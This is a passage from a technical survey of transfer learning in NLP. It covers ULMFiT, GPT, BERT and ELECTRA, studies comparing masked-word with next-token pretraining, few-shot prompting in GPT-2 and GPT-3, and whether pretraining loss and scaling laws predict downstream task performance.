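ELMo still needed a separate, specially designed system for each task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, turned the language model itself into the classifier. They argued that earlier attempts at fine-tuning had failed because researchers did it badly: the networks overfitted small datasets and lost what they had learned in pretraining, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Their method, ULMFiT, uses an ordinary language model with three LSTM layers and has three stages:

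1. Train the language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue training it, still as a language model, on the text of the downstream task.
3. Add two new layers that predict the label, and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples.

Several techniques limit forgetting. In the second and third stages, each layer has a learning rate 2.6 times lower than the layer above it, because lower layers hold more general features. The learning rate also rises briefly and then falls slowly. The third stage adds gradual unfreezing. Only the last layer trains during the first pass through the data, and each later pass adds the next layer down until the whole network is training.

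ULMFiT had the lowest error on all six datasets that Howard and Ruder tried, which covered sentiment, topics and question types. On IMDB its error was 4.6 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for the best earlier system. That result came from averaging the predictions of a forward and a backward model, but a single model also beat the earlier system, with an error of 5.3 per cent. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports somewhat worse results from rerunning the published code.

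ULMFiT's results with few labels attracted particular interest. With 100 labelled IMDB reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When the second stage could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones. *The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets* (2019) also finds that ULMFiT outperforms traditional classifiers on small labelled sets of Dutch book reviews.

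Howard and Ruder tested each stage by leaving it out. The table combines results from several of their experiments, all for single models on validation data:

| Percentage wrong | IMDB, 25,000 examples | Question types, 5,500 examples | News topics, 120,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained from scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| No Wikipedia pretraining | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| No language-model training on the task's text | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
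| All three stages | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

The second row evidently includes language-model training on the task's own text, since its errors are much lower than those in the first. On the two larger datasets, most of the benefit could be had without Wikipedia, by training the model to predict words in the reviews or news stories themselves. Pretraining on general text from Wikipedia helped most on the small dataset of short questions, where the task supplied little text and the gain was large. It helped only slightly on the largest dataset.

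Gradual unfreezing helped less by itself than its prominence suggests. Compared with fine-tuning all layers at once, it lowered the IMDB error from 6.87 to 6.37 per cent and did not change the error on the other two datasets. Adding the rising and falling learning rate reduced the IMDB error to 5.04 per cent.

### GPT: one transformer for many kinds of task

ULMFiT only classified single texts. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that could also compare sentences and answer questions, with almost no change to the network. This model became known as GPT.

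GPT is a transformer decoder. An LSTM passes information along one word at a time, whereas a transformer lets each token draw directly on any earlier token in its window. In each layer, the network computes three vectors from every token's current vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The new information for token $t$ is a weighted average of values:

$$\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\,v_i\qquad\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

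where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose the network is processing "barked" in "the dog barked", and the scaled dot products are 0 for "the", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "barked" itself. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so most of the new information comes from "dog". The sums cover only tokens up to $t$, which keeps the next token hidden while the network learns to predict it. After this step, called attention, a small network processes each token separately. GPT has 12 such layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights, and 768 numbers per token. It also adds a vector for each position to the input, because attention alone ignores word order.

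Pretraining was pure next-token prediction on more than 7,000 unpublished books, from the collection that Kiros and colleagues had used, in passages of 512 tokens. For each downstream task, Radford and colleagues rewrote the input as a single sequence with special start, separator and end tokens:

| Task | Input sequence |
|---|---|
| Classifying one text | The text |
| Natural language inference | First sentence, separator, second sentence |
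| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | Both orders separately, with the two resulting vectors added together |
| Multiple-choice questions | Document and question, separator, one answer, with a separate sequence for each answer |

A new output layer makes its prediction from the vector of the last token, the only one that can depend on the whole input. For natural language inference, which has three labels, this layer has 2,304 weights, and the special tokens add another 2,304. The pretrained network has roughly 116 million, so almost all the weights used for the task start from pretrained values.

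During fine-tuning, the network also continues to predict the next token of the task's text. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{LM}}$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. This auxiliary loss combines in one step what ULMFiT does in its second and third stages.

The next table gives the results on twelve datasets. Depending on the dataset, the score is accuracy, F1 or a correlation multiplied by 100. The last column gives the scores of the same network trained on each task from random weights, which Radford and colleagues tried on eight of the datasets.

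| Dataset and task | Best earlier result | GPT | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, inference | 89.3 | 89.9 | – |
| MultiNLI, inference (mean of two test sets) | 80.4 | 81.8 | 75.7 |
| QNLI, inference | 82.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| SciTail, inference | 83.3 | 88.3 | – |
| RTE, inference | 61.7 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| RACE, school exam questions | 53.3 | 59.0 | – |
| Story Cloze, choosing a story's ending | 77.6 | 86.5 | – |
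| MRPC, same meaning | 86.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| QQP, same question | 66.1 | 70.3 | 65.5 |
| STS-B, degree of similarity | 81.0 | 82.0 | 30.9 |
| SST-2, sentiment | 93.2 | 91.3 | 84.0 |
| CoLA, grammatical or not | 35.0 | 45.4 | 18.9 |

GPT set a new best score on nine of the twelve tasks. It fell short on RTE, which has only 2,490 training examples, so pretraining did not always make up for a small dataset. On sentiment classification, it scored below a byte-level LSTM of the same type as the one with the sentiment unit.

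Without pretraining, the average over the eight datasets fell from 74.7 to 59.9. All eight scores fell, but STS-B and CoLA account for two-thirds of the drop, and the average loss on the other six was 6.7 points. The comparison also overstates the benefit of pretraining, because a 12-layer transformer with random weights is a poor choice for a dataset as small as STS-B, which has about 5,700 examples. It scored 30.9 on STS-B, whereas an earlier system of a different design had reached 81.0.

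Removing the auxiliary loss raised the average slightly, to 75.0. The loss improved results on the inference tasks and QQP but worsened them on the rest. Replacing the transformer with a pretrained LSTM lowered the average to 69.1. That LSTM had only one layer, so the test changed the network's size as well as its type. The pretrained LSTM still did better than the transformer without pretraining on every dataset except MultiNLI.

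Radford and colleagues also varied how many layers they transferred. Copying only the token vectors helped, as one would expect from word2vec. Each additional layer improved results further, and copying all twelve raised them by up to 9 per cent on MultiNLI. The pretrained model could also do some tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". These methods worked better with longer pretraining.

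### Why opinions changed, and what the comparisons left open

Two years earlier, in *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) had called the existing evidence on transfer between language tasks inconsistent. Howard and Ruder cite that paper when they say that most researchers thought fine-tuning unhelpful. The 2018 results were harder to dismiss because each method worked on many tasks with few changes. ELMo improved six different systems, and GPT replaced task-specific systems with a single network. Pretraining also reduced the need for labelled data, which made it attractive to people who had a few hundred examples and could not label more.

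The 2018 papers are much weaker evidence about which ingredient was responsible, because the systems differ in almost every respect:

| System | Pretraining task | Pretraining text | Network | Use on the downstream task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Translation | 7 million sentence pairs | 2 LSTM layers, 300 units each way | Frozen |
| ELMo | Next word and previous word | 800 million words of news | 2 LSTM layers, 4,096 units each way | Frozen, with learned mixing |
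| ULMFiT | Next word, with a second model for the previous word | 103 million words of Wikipedia | 3 LSTM layers, 1,150 units | Fine-tuned |
| GPT | Next token | Over 7,000 books | 12 transformer layers | Fine-tuned |

ELMo raised question-answering F1 by 4.7 points and CoVe by 1.8, each over its own baseline, but ELMo's network was also far larger. On IMDB reviews, ULMFiT had an error rate of 4.6 per cent and CoVe 8.2 per cent, but ULMFiT had also trained on the text of the reviews, and the CoVe classifier read only the first 200 words of each. GPT scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, where the best system with ELMo had scored 68.9. Radford and colleagues credit GPT's transformer and the long passages in the books it was trained on, whereas ELMo's training text had its sentences shuffled. They did not train a transformer on shuffled sentences or fine-tune ELMo, so their results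 do not separate the effects of architecture, training text and fine-tuning. BERT, which followed later in 2018, also changed the training objective.

GPT and the forward half of ULMFiT used only next-word prediction for pretraining, so their results are direct evidence that features learned this way help across many tasks.

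## Next-word prediction against other training objectives

The results of GPT and ULMFiT do not show whether training on the same text with another objective would have worked as well. Later comparisons suggest that it often would have. In networks of up to a billion weights, learning to fill in hidden words has usually produced better features than next-word prediction for classifying texts, searching documents and answering questions. Next-word prediction became the standard objective largely for reasons other than the quality of its features.

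### Language modelling against translation

Comparing CoVe with ELMo could not show whether translation or language modelling was the better pretraining task, because ELMo's network was far larger. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made a fairer comparison by training similar LSTMs on text from the same source. Each LSTM learned to translate English into German, predict words, predict the next sentence as skip-thought does, or reproduce its input. They then froze the networks and trained probes to recover each word's part of speech and its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels for how a word combines with its neighbours.

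A forward and a backward language model together did best. Trained on 1 million sentences, the pair beat translation models trained on 5 million and skip-thought models trained on 63 million. The forward model alone trailed the pair by 2 percentage points on parts of speech and by 8 on supertags, so the result is stronger evidence for word prediction in both directions than for next-word prediction alone. Zhang and Bowman also note that their language models, like the probes, made one prediction per word, which may have helped the language models.

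Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, compared many more pretraining tasks, this time by their effect on the nine GLUE tasks. They pretrained a two-layer LSTM on each task and froze it. Forward and backward language models trained on 4 million Wikipedia sentences averaged 70.1 on GLUE. A model trained to translate into German, on 3.4 million sentence pairs, averaged 68.1, no better than an untrained LSTM at 68.2.

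The best language model, trained on 30 million sentences, scored 70.4. About 70 per cent of its 2.2-point gain over the untrained LSTM came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 16.9 to 30.7. The untrained LSTM was a strong baseline because every network in the experiment received its word representations from ELMo's pretrained input layer. Gains over it therefore measure only the effect of pretraining the layers above that input layer.

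### BERT: predicting hidden words

GPT's attention hides all the tokens that come later. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted a network that could use the text on both sides of every word, so they hid some of the words instead. Their program selects 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict the original token at each selected position:

$$L=-\sum_{i\in S}\ln P(w_i\mid \tilde w)$$

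Here $S$ is the set of selected positions and $\tilde w$ is the whole passage after the program alters it. The program replaces 80 per cent of the selected tokens with a mask symbol and 10 per cent with random tokens, and leaves the other 10 per cent unchanged. In a passage of 512 tokens, it selects about 77, masks about 61 of them, replaces about 8 with random tokens and leaves about 8 unchanged.

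This mixture is used because the mask symbol never occurs in downstream text. A network that made predictions only at mask symbols could learn poor representations of ordinary words. With the mixture, any word might be wrong or need predicting, so the network has to represent all of them well. Compared with masking every selected token, the mixture raised F1 on named-entity recognition from 94.0 to 94.9 with frozen features and from 94.9 to 95.4 with fine-tuning. It made no real difference on natural language inference.

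BERT also learned a second task, judging whether one passage had followed another in the original text. The smaller of its two versions was about the size of GPT and averaged 79.6 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with GPT's 75.1. But it had trained on Wikipedia as well as books, and had processed four times as many words. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained a left-to-right network on BERT's own data:

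| Pretraining | MultiNLI, inference | QNLI, inference | MRPC, same meaning | SST-2, sentiment | SQuAD, question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words and passage order (BERT) | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Hidden words only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Next token only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Next token only, with a new two-way LSTM added for fine-tuning | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

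Predicting hidden words gave better results than predicting the next token on all five tasks, but by less than two points on three of them. The 10-point gap in question answering is hard to interpret because the next-token network stayed left-to-right during fine-tuning, so its prediction of whether a word began the answer could not use any later words. Adding a bidirectional LSTM closed 70 per cent of the gap, so most of it probably came from this restriction and not from worse pretrained features. The same LSTM did not improve the MRPC score, where the gap was almost as large.

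### ELECTRA: spotting replaced words

BERT gets a training signal from only 15 per cent of its tokens. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) designed a task that gets one from every token. Suppose "barked" is hidden in "the dog barked loudly". A small masked-word network fills the gap, perhaps with "slept", and the main network then labels each of the four words as original or replaced. If the small network chooses "barked", the correct label is "original". The two networks train together, but only the main one is used for downstream tasks.

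ELECTRA's training task is close to Collobert and Weston's ranking task from 2008, but their replacements were random words and usually easy to spot. ELECTRA uses plausible replacements, and its network classifies every position instead of one. Clark and colleagues compare ELECTRA to a much larger version of word2vec's CBOW model with negative sampling.

ELECTRA did better than BERT when both had the same size, training text and amount of computation. Its GLUE average was 79.9 to BERT's 75.1 with 14 million weights, 85.1 to 82.2 with 110 million, and 89.0 to 87.2 with 335 million. The last comparison may overstate ELECTRA's advantage, because the BERT network in it did notably worse than RoBERTa, which also predicts masked words and used slightly less computation.

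A further experiment changed BERT into ELECTRA step by step, again with equal computation:

| What the network does | Positions with a training signal | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts hidden words (BERT) | 15% | 82.2 |
| The same, but with plausible words in place of the mask symbol | 15% | 82.4 |
| Labels words as original or replaced, at the selected positions only | 15% | 82.4 |
| Predicts the original word everywhere | All | 84.3 |
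| Labels words as original or replaced everywhere (ELECTRA) | All | 85.0 |

When the training signal came from only 15 per cent of positions, predicting words and labelling them gave the same score. Extending the signal to all positions raised the scores by 1.9 and 2.6 points respectively. The number of positions a network learns from therefore mattered more here than the task. Next-token prediction also has a signal at every position, but it lacks the context to the right.

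In 2019, Raffel and colleagues at Google compared training objectives for T5, a transformer that treats every task as turning one text into another (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). Training T5 to fill in hidden words gave better results on most tasks than a form of language modelling in which the network predicts the rest of a passage from its start. Different ways of hiding words gave similar results, but training it to restore shuffled words to their original order worked clearly worse.

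### Controlled comparisons from 2025

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of masking against next-token prediction in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* An encoder is a transformer in which every token can draw on the tokens on both sides. The team trained networks with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Unlike Devlin and colleagues, they let every network draw on the tokens on both sides during fine-tuning, including the networks pretrained on next-token prediction. They also tried six learning rates and five random seeds for every network and dataset.

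The table shows the networks with 610 million weights, after 42,000 training steps each. Masking hid 40 per cent of the tokens. The last column is for a network that was trained to predict next tokens for the first 10,000 steps and hidden tokens for the rest.

| Average over three datasets | Hidden tokens | Next token | Next token, then hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences and pairs, accuracy | 87.00 | 83.58 | 87.85 |
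| Finding names, F1 | 92.21 | 92.69 | 93.07 |
| Question answering, F1 | 62.77 | 42.09 | 67.77 |
| Document search, ranking score | 79.55 | 76.20 | 79.88 |

The differences behind these averages were uneven. In classification, the two objectives were nearly equal on sentiment (91.4 and 91.1), and most of the gap came from inference (82.6 and 75.5). In question answering, two-thirds of the gap came from one dataset, ReCoRD, where the next-token network scored 0.4 and the masked one 39.9. On SQuAD the scores were 69.4 and 77.8. The next-token network's small lead on names disappeared when the masked network hid 20 per cent of the tokens instead of 40.

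Networks trained to predict the next token learned faster at first, leading by 5 points in classification and 17 in document search after 2,000 steps. By 40,000 steps, networks trained to predict masked tokens were about 3 points ahead on both. Next-token features were less sensitive to the learning rate used in fine-tuning.

Next-token pretraining probably taught the networks much of what the tasks required but gave them no practice in using the words to the right. The mixed network in the last column spent a quarter of its training on next tokens and had the highest average in all four groups, though its lead in document search was within the margin of error. This suggests that next-token prediction did not teach it poor features. In a second experiment, networks that had finished pretraining each received another 22,000 steps of masking. Those that had started with next tokens then did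 better in classification (88.4 to 87.5) and on names than those that had started with masking. They did about equally well in document search and slightly worse in question answering (66.6 to 67.7). Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps, which may have been too few for the next-token networks to learn to use the words to the right.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, reached a less favourable conclusion about switching. Their Ettin networks come in pairs with 17 million to 1 billion weights, one trained on hidden tokens and one on next tokens, with otherwise identical designs and data. Most of them trained on about 2 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as in the other study. Weller and colleagues then trained each finished network on the opposite objective for 50 billion more tokens. The results for networks with 400 million weights were:

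| Pretraining | MultiNLI, accuracy | Document search | Average of ten tests that use text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Next token | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Next token, then hidden tokens | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Hidden tokens, then next token | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

Each objective did best on the tasks closest to it. The masked network with 150 million weights scored 89.2 on inference, compared with 88.2 for the next-token network with 400 million. Switching a next-token network to predicting masked tokens did not improve its performance on inference, but it closed about two-thirds of the gap with masked networks in document search, and nearly all of it for networks with a billion weights.

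Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scale. They argue that a next-token network trained on only 100 billion tokens benefits from having a training signal at every position, and that this advantage fades as the amount of text grows. The early lead of next-token networks in the other study fits this explanation. But the Ettin networks also had a much shorter masking stage relative to their original pretraining. This second stage covered about 50 billion tokens in both studies, which was half as much as the original pretraining in the other study but only 2.5 per cent as much for the Ettin networks. Neither study varied this share with trillions of tokens, so it remains unclear whether a longer second stage would have let the Ettin networks catch up.

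### Sentence vectors from next-token networks

Many search systems represent each text by a single vector, often the last token's hidden state in the final layer of a large network trained to predict the next token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Embeddings* that this can work badly because training shapes that state to predict one token, so two texts likely to be followed by the same word can get similar vectors. A report of a merger and a report of an operation might both lead up to the word "done", although they have little else in common.

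They instead averaged the value vectors, which attention combines when it passes information between tokens. To compare these with hidden states, they split long documents in two and tried to match each beginning with its ending. Value vectors gave better matches in the deeper layers. On 14 tasks, including search and clustering, averaged value vectors from two networks with 7 and 8 billion weights also did better overall than averaged hidden states, without any further training. A next-token network can therefore hold more information about a whole text than its final layer shows, and comparisons that use only that layer may underestimate the quality of its features.

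### Predicting further ahead, or in hidden space

Other researchers keep next-token prediction and add a second objective. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict tokens beyond the next one. After "the dog", one layer would predict "barked" and another "loudly". This is meant to make the network plan over longer stretches of text.

*NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a target that is a vector instead of a token. The next-token loss depends on a hidden state $h_t$ only through its dot products with the output vectors of the vocabulary. If the likely words had the output vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third entry of $h_t$ would have no effect on the choice between them, and training would barely constrain it. In the paper's experiments with ordinary next-token training, the hidden states of different tokens increasingly pointed in similar directions and used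 fewer dimensions.

Their method, next implicit token prediction, also requires the network to predict $z_{t+1}$, the vector that its own early layers compute for the next token:

$$L=L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\left(1-\cos\bigl(g(h_t),\,z_{t+1}\bigr)\right)$$

Here $g$ is a small network that converts the final hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The target is a contextual representation, which training treats as fixed. In a network with 9 billion weights, the extra term raised accuracy by 5.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and by 4.3 points on CommonsenseQA, with about 2 per cent more computation. The gains show that a network trained only on next-token prediction does not learn as much as it could from a given text. Every network still trained on next tokens, so the results don't show that the new term could replace next-token prediction.

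### Why next-word prediction became the default

One practical advantage of next-word prediction is that every position provides a training signal. A passage of 512 tokens gives a next-token network about 500 predictions to learn from, while BERT gets 77. This helps explain why next-token networks learn faster at first, but it does not make their final features better. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the masked networks overtook them on most tasks. ELECTRA also gets a signal at every position, without predicting the next word.

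The more important advantage is that a next-token network can generate text by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Masked-word prediction is less suited to this. Suppose a sentence ends with two hidden words that are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". BERT's loss scores the two positions separately, so it is lowest when BERT gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Sampling both words at once would produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. Once a next-token network has generated "New", it gives "York" a probability close to one.

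A masked network can also fill one gap at a time, which Weller and colleagues tested by adding mask symbols to the end of the text. Their masked network with a billion weights answered 7.6 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 29.3 per cent for its next-token counterpart. This is a good reason to choose next-token prediction when a single network must both write and classify, even if a masked network of the same size would classify better.

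This preference has also affected which networks are available to compare. Weller and colleagues note that the leading text-embedding models in 2025 were next-token networks with at least 7 billion weights, adapted to the task. They expect a masked network with 3 billion weights would beat these models, but that prediction remains untested for lack of large masked networks.

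## Scale, prompting, and whether better prediction means better transfer

Until 2018, using a language model for another task nearly always meant training on that task's labelled examples. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2019 and 2020, could do some tasks without further training. They were also far larger than earlier networks. Their builders judged progress during pretraining mainly by log loss. Using log loss this way assumes that a lower loss leads to better results on other tasks, which later studies found only partly true.

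### Tasks written as text

A prompt is the text that a language model has to continue. A prompt for translation might be:

```
Translate English to French.
cheese => fromage
apple => pomme
bread =>
```

A good next-token model should give "pain" a high probability, because that word continues the pattern. The solved examples partly serve as training data, but the network's weights don't change. Researchers call prompting with solved examples few-shot, and prompting without them zero-shot.

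Radford, Wu and colleagues described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). It had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as GPT, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. Without fine-tuning, it predicted 63 per cent of the final words correctly on LAMBADA, compared with 59 per cent for the best earlier system. It was much weaker on other tasks, and answered only 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly. The researchers prompted it to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one, but its summaries matched human ones barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

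GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported these percentages of correct answers in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020):

| Task | No examples | Several examples |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7 | 9.3 |

On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0 and the best fine-tuned system 89.0. On the SuperGLUE task of judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing. Later models have passed these scores.

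Prompting changed what researchers meant by transfer. Instead of testing a network's features with a probe or a fine-tuned classifier, they could test whether the network's own predictions contained the answer. The score then also depended on the prompt's wording. On LAMBADA, for instance, the examples in GPT-3's prompt indicated that the answer should be a single word, so part of the gain from adding them came from making the question clearer.

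It is also harder to tell whether a task is new to a prompted network. Web pages contain word lists, translated phrases and quizzes, so a network trained to predict the next token of web text gets some practice at translating and answering questions. OpenAI removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training data, but about 10 megabytes of French remained.

### Pretraining as a quantity of data

Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer by asking how much extra downstream data pretraining is worth. For networks that move from English text to Python, the constant $k$ in their formula is 19,000. With 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

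$$D_T=19{,}000\times(300{,}000)^{0.18}\times(40{,}000{,}000)^{0.38}\approx1.4\times10^{8}$$

Pretraining is then equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. The measured multiple for this network was about a thousand, so the formula can be off by a factor of two in a single case. With ten times as much fine-tuning data, $D_T$ grows by only half, so the multiple falls from 475 to 72. Making the network ten times as large raises $D_T$ by a factor of 2.4.

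The pretraining text also matters. When half of it was code in languages other than Python, $k$ rose to 210,000 and the exponent on the fine-tuning data fell from 0.18 to 0.096. For the same network and 300,000 characters, pretraining is then worth about 550 million characters, nearly four times as much as with English text alone.

Some of the apparent transfer could have come from Python code hidden in the English text. The larger networks' zero-shot results were about what one would expect if 0.3 per cent of the text had been Python, so Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pretraining text. If hidden Python had explained the results, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python data, but the amount increased by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

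They also applied the formula to a network of GPT-3's size. With almost no fine-tuning data, pretraining on text would help as much as training on 370 million characters of Python, and 300 characters of examples would multiply that amount by 2.8. They thought this might help explain why GPT-3's few-shot scores on SuperGLUE were 10 to 15 points above its zero-shot scores. But they called the estimate speculative, because it treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data, and because GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than any network in their experiments.

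*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* uses a different formula for the loss $L$ after fine-tuning:

$$L=(G+A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta}+E$$

Here $p$ is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $G$ is the transfer gap, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The remaining letters are constants. To find what pretraining is worth, one can ask how much fine-tuning data would give the same loss with no pretraining, when $p=1$. The answer is $f$ multiplied by

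$$\left(\frac{G+A}{G+A\,p^{-\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This factor does not depend on $f$, whereas the factor in Hernandez and colleagues' formula shrinks as the fine-tuning data grow. The choice of formula therefore affects whether collecting more labelled data looks worthwhile, and at most one of the two can hold over a wide range.

### Equal loss, different features

Both formulas measure success by log loss, but most downstream tasks use other scores. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether networks with the same pretraining loss transfer equally well. They used masked-word prediction on simplified text from generators whose true probabilities they could compute, so they knew the lowest loss any network could reach. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen features to recover hidden grammatical categories. The table shows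 results for text from an artificial grammar:

| Source of the features | Pretraining loss | Task A, accuracy | Task B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Network trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

For the last row, the classifier received the correct probabilities of the hidden words instead of a network's features. These probabilities had the lowest possible loss but gave the worst results. Useful features therefore contain something that the predictions alone do not, and two networks can make the same predictions from features of different quality.

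Larger networks also had better features than smaller networks with nearly the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on three kinds of text. In a single training run, downstream accuracy kept rising after the loss stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues found that the networks with better features were "flatter", meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss less. The network trained to transfer badly was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary one, and it scored 50.2 per cent on a third task, compared with 55.7 for the ordinary network. Ordinary training tends towards flat solutions because each update uses a random sample of text, so the weights keep shifting after the loss has settled. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a basic form of gradient descent, these shifts gradually lead to flatter solutions.

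The differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum, which language models trained on real text do not reach. Loss alone therefore does not determine transfer, but the results don't show how large the differences are in practice. Flatness also failed to predict transfer reliably in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), which examines networks trained on text descriptions of molecules. Their pretraining loss fell steadily with scale, while downstream results varied by task. No single measure was reliable, so the paper recommends testing candidate networks on a small sample of the target task.

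### How often loss predicts a task score

Training a large network costs too much to try every option, so developers train small ones and extrapolate. In the simplest case, the score $y$ on a task depends on the validation loss $L$ through

$$y=a\,e^{cL}+b$$

Researchers fit the three constants on small networks and predict the score of a large one from its expected loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39 per cent) showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, as the loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

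The choice of validation text can reverse a conclusion about which pretraining corpus transfers better at a given loss. Networks pretrained on different corpora need a shared validation text, because their pretraining losses are not comparable. Lourie and colleagues compared two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. At a given validation loss, the networks trained on RedPajama did better when the validation text was C4, but the networks trained on C4 did better when it was computer code.

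Some of the irregularity came from the measurements. The trend on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was clean in one study but irregular in Gadre's, which used fewer answer choices. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in a study whose networks had similar losses, but a clearer one in a study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make downstream results more predictable.

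*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) replies that loss and ability are closely related as long as the pretraining data stay the same. It relies on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which the relation held across changes in network size, design and even tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This fits the reversal on CoQA, which came from comparing different corpora, but it does not explain all the irregular tasks.

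*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives stronger support to loss as a predictor. It plotted average accuracy on five tasks against validation loss, and networks of different sizes, with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on one curve. Small networks score near chance on harder tasks such as mathematics problems, so for those tasks it measured how well a network predicted the correct answer. That measure is a kind of log loss, so its close relation to validation loss is less surprising than the result for accuracy.

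Average accuracy over five tasks can be predictable even when accuracy on individual tasks is not. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies a lot during training, especially in small networks, and cites earlier findings that averages are easier to predict. The 39 per cent figure refers to individual tasks. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two similar networks is better overall, but a poor guide to whether a network will do well on a particular task.

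### When longer pretraining hurts

These results all concern networks before fine-tuning, and the relation is weaker afterwards. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) fine-tuned five groups of networks on reasoning tasks. The networks within a group differed in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during pretraining. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better results, but in three of the groups some networks did worse after fine-tuning than others with a higher loss, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss was not always best for the later task.

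Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which more pretraining improved a network but made its fine-tuned version worse. They fine-tuned published snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open network with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the snapshots improved steadily with more training, up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token snapshot did up to 3 per cent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent worse on school science questions. Overall, it did no better than a snapshot trained on half as many tokens.

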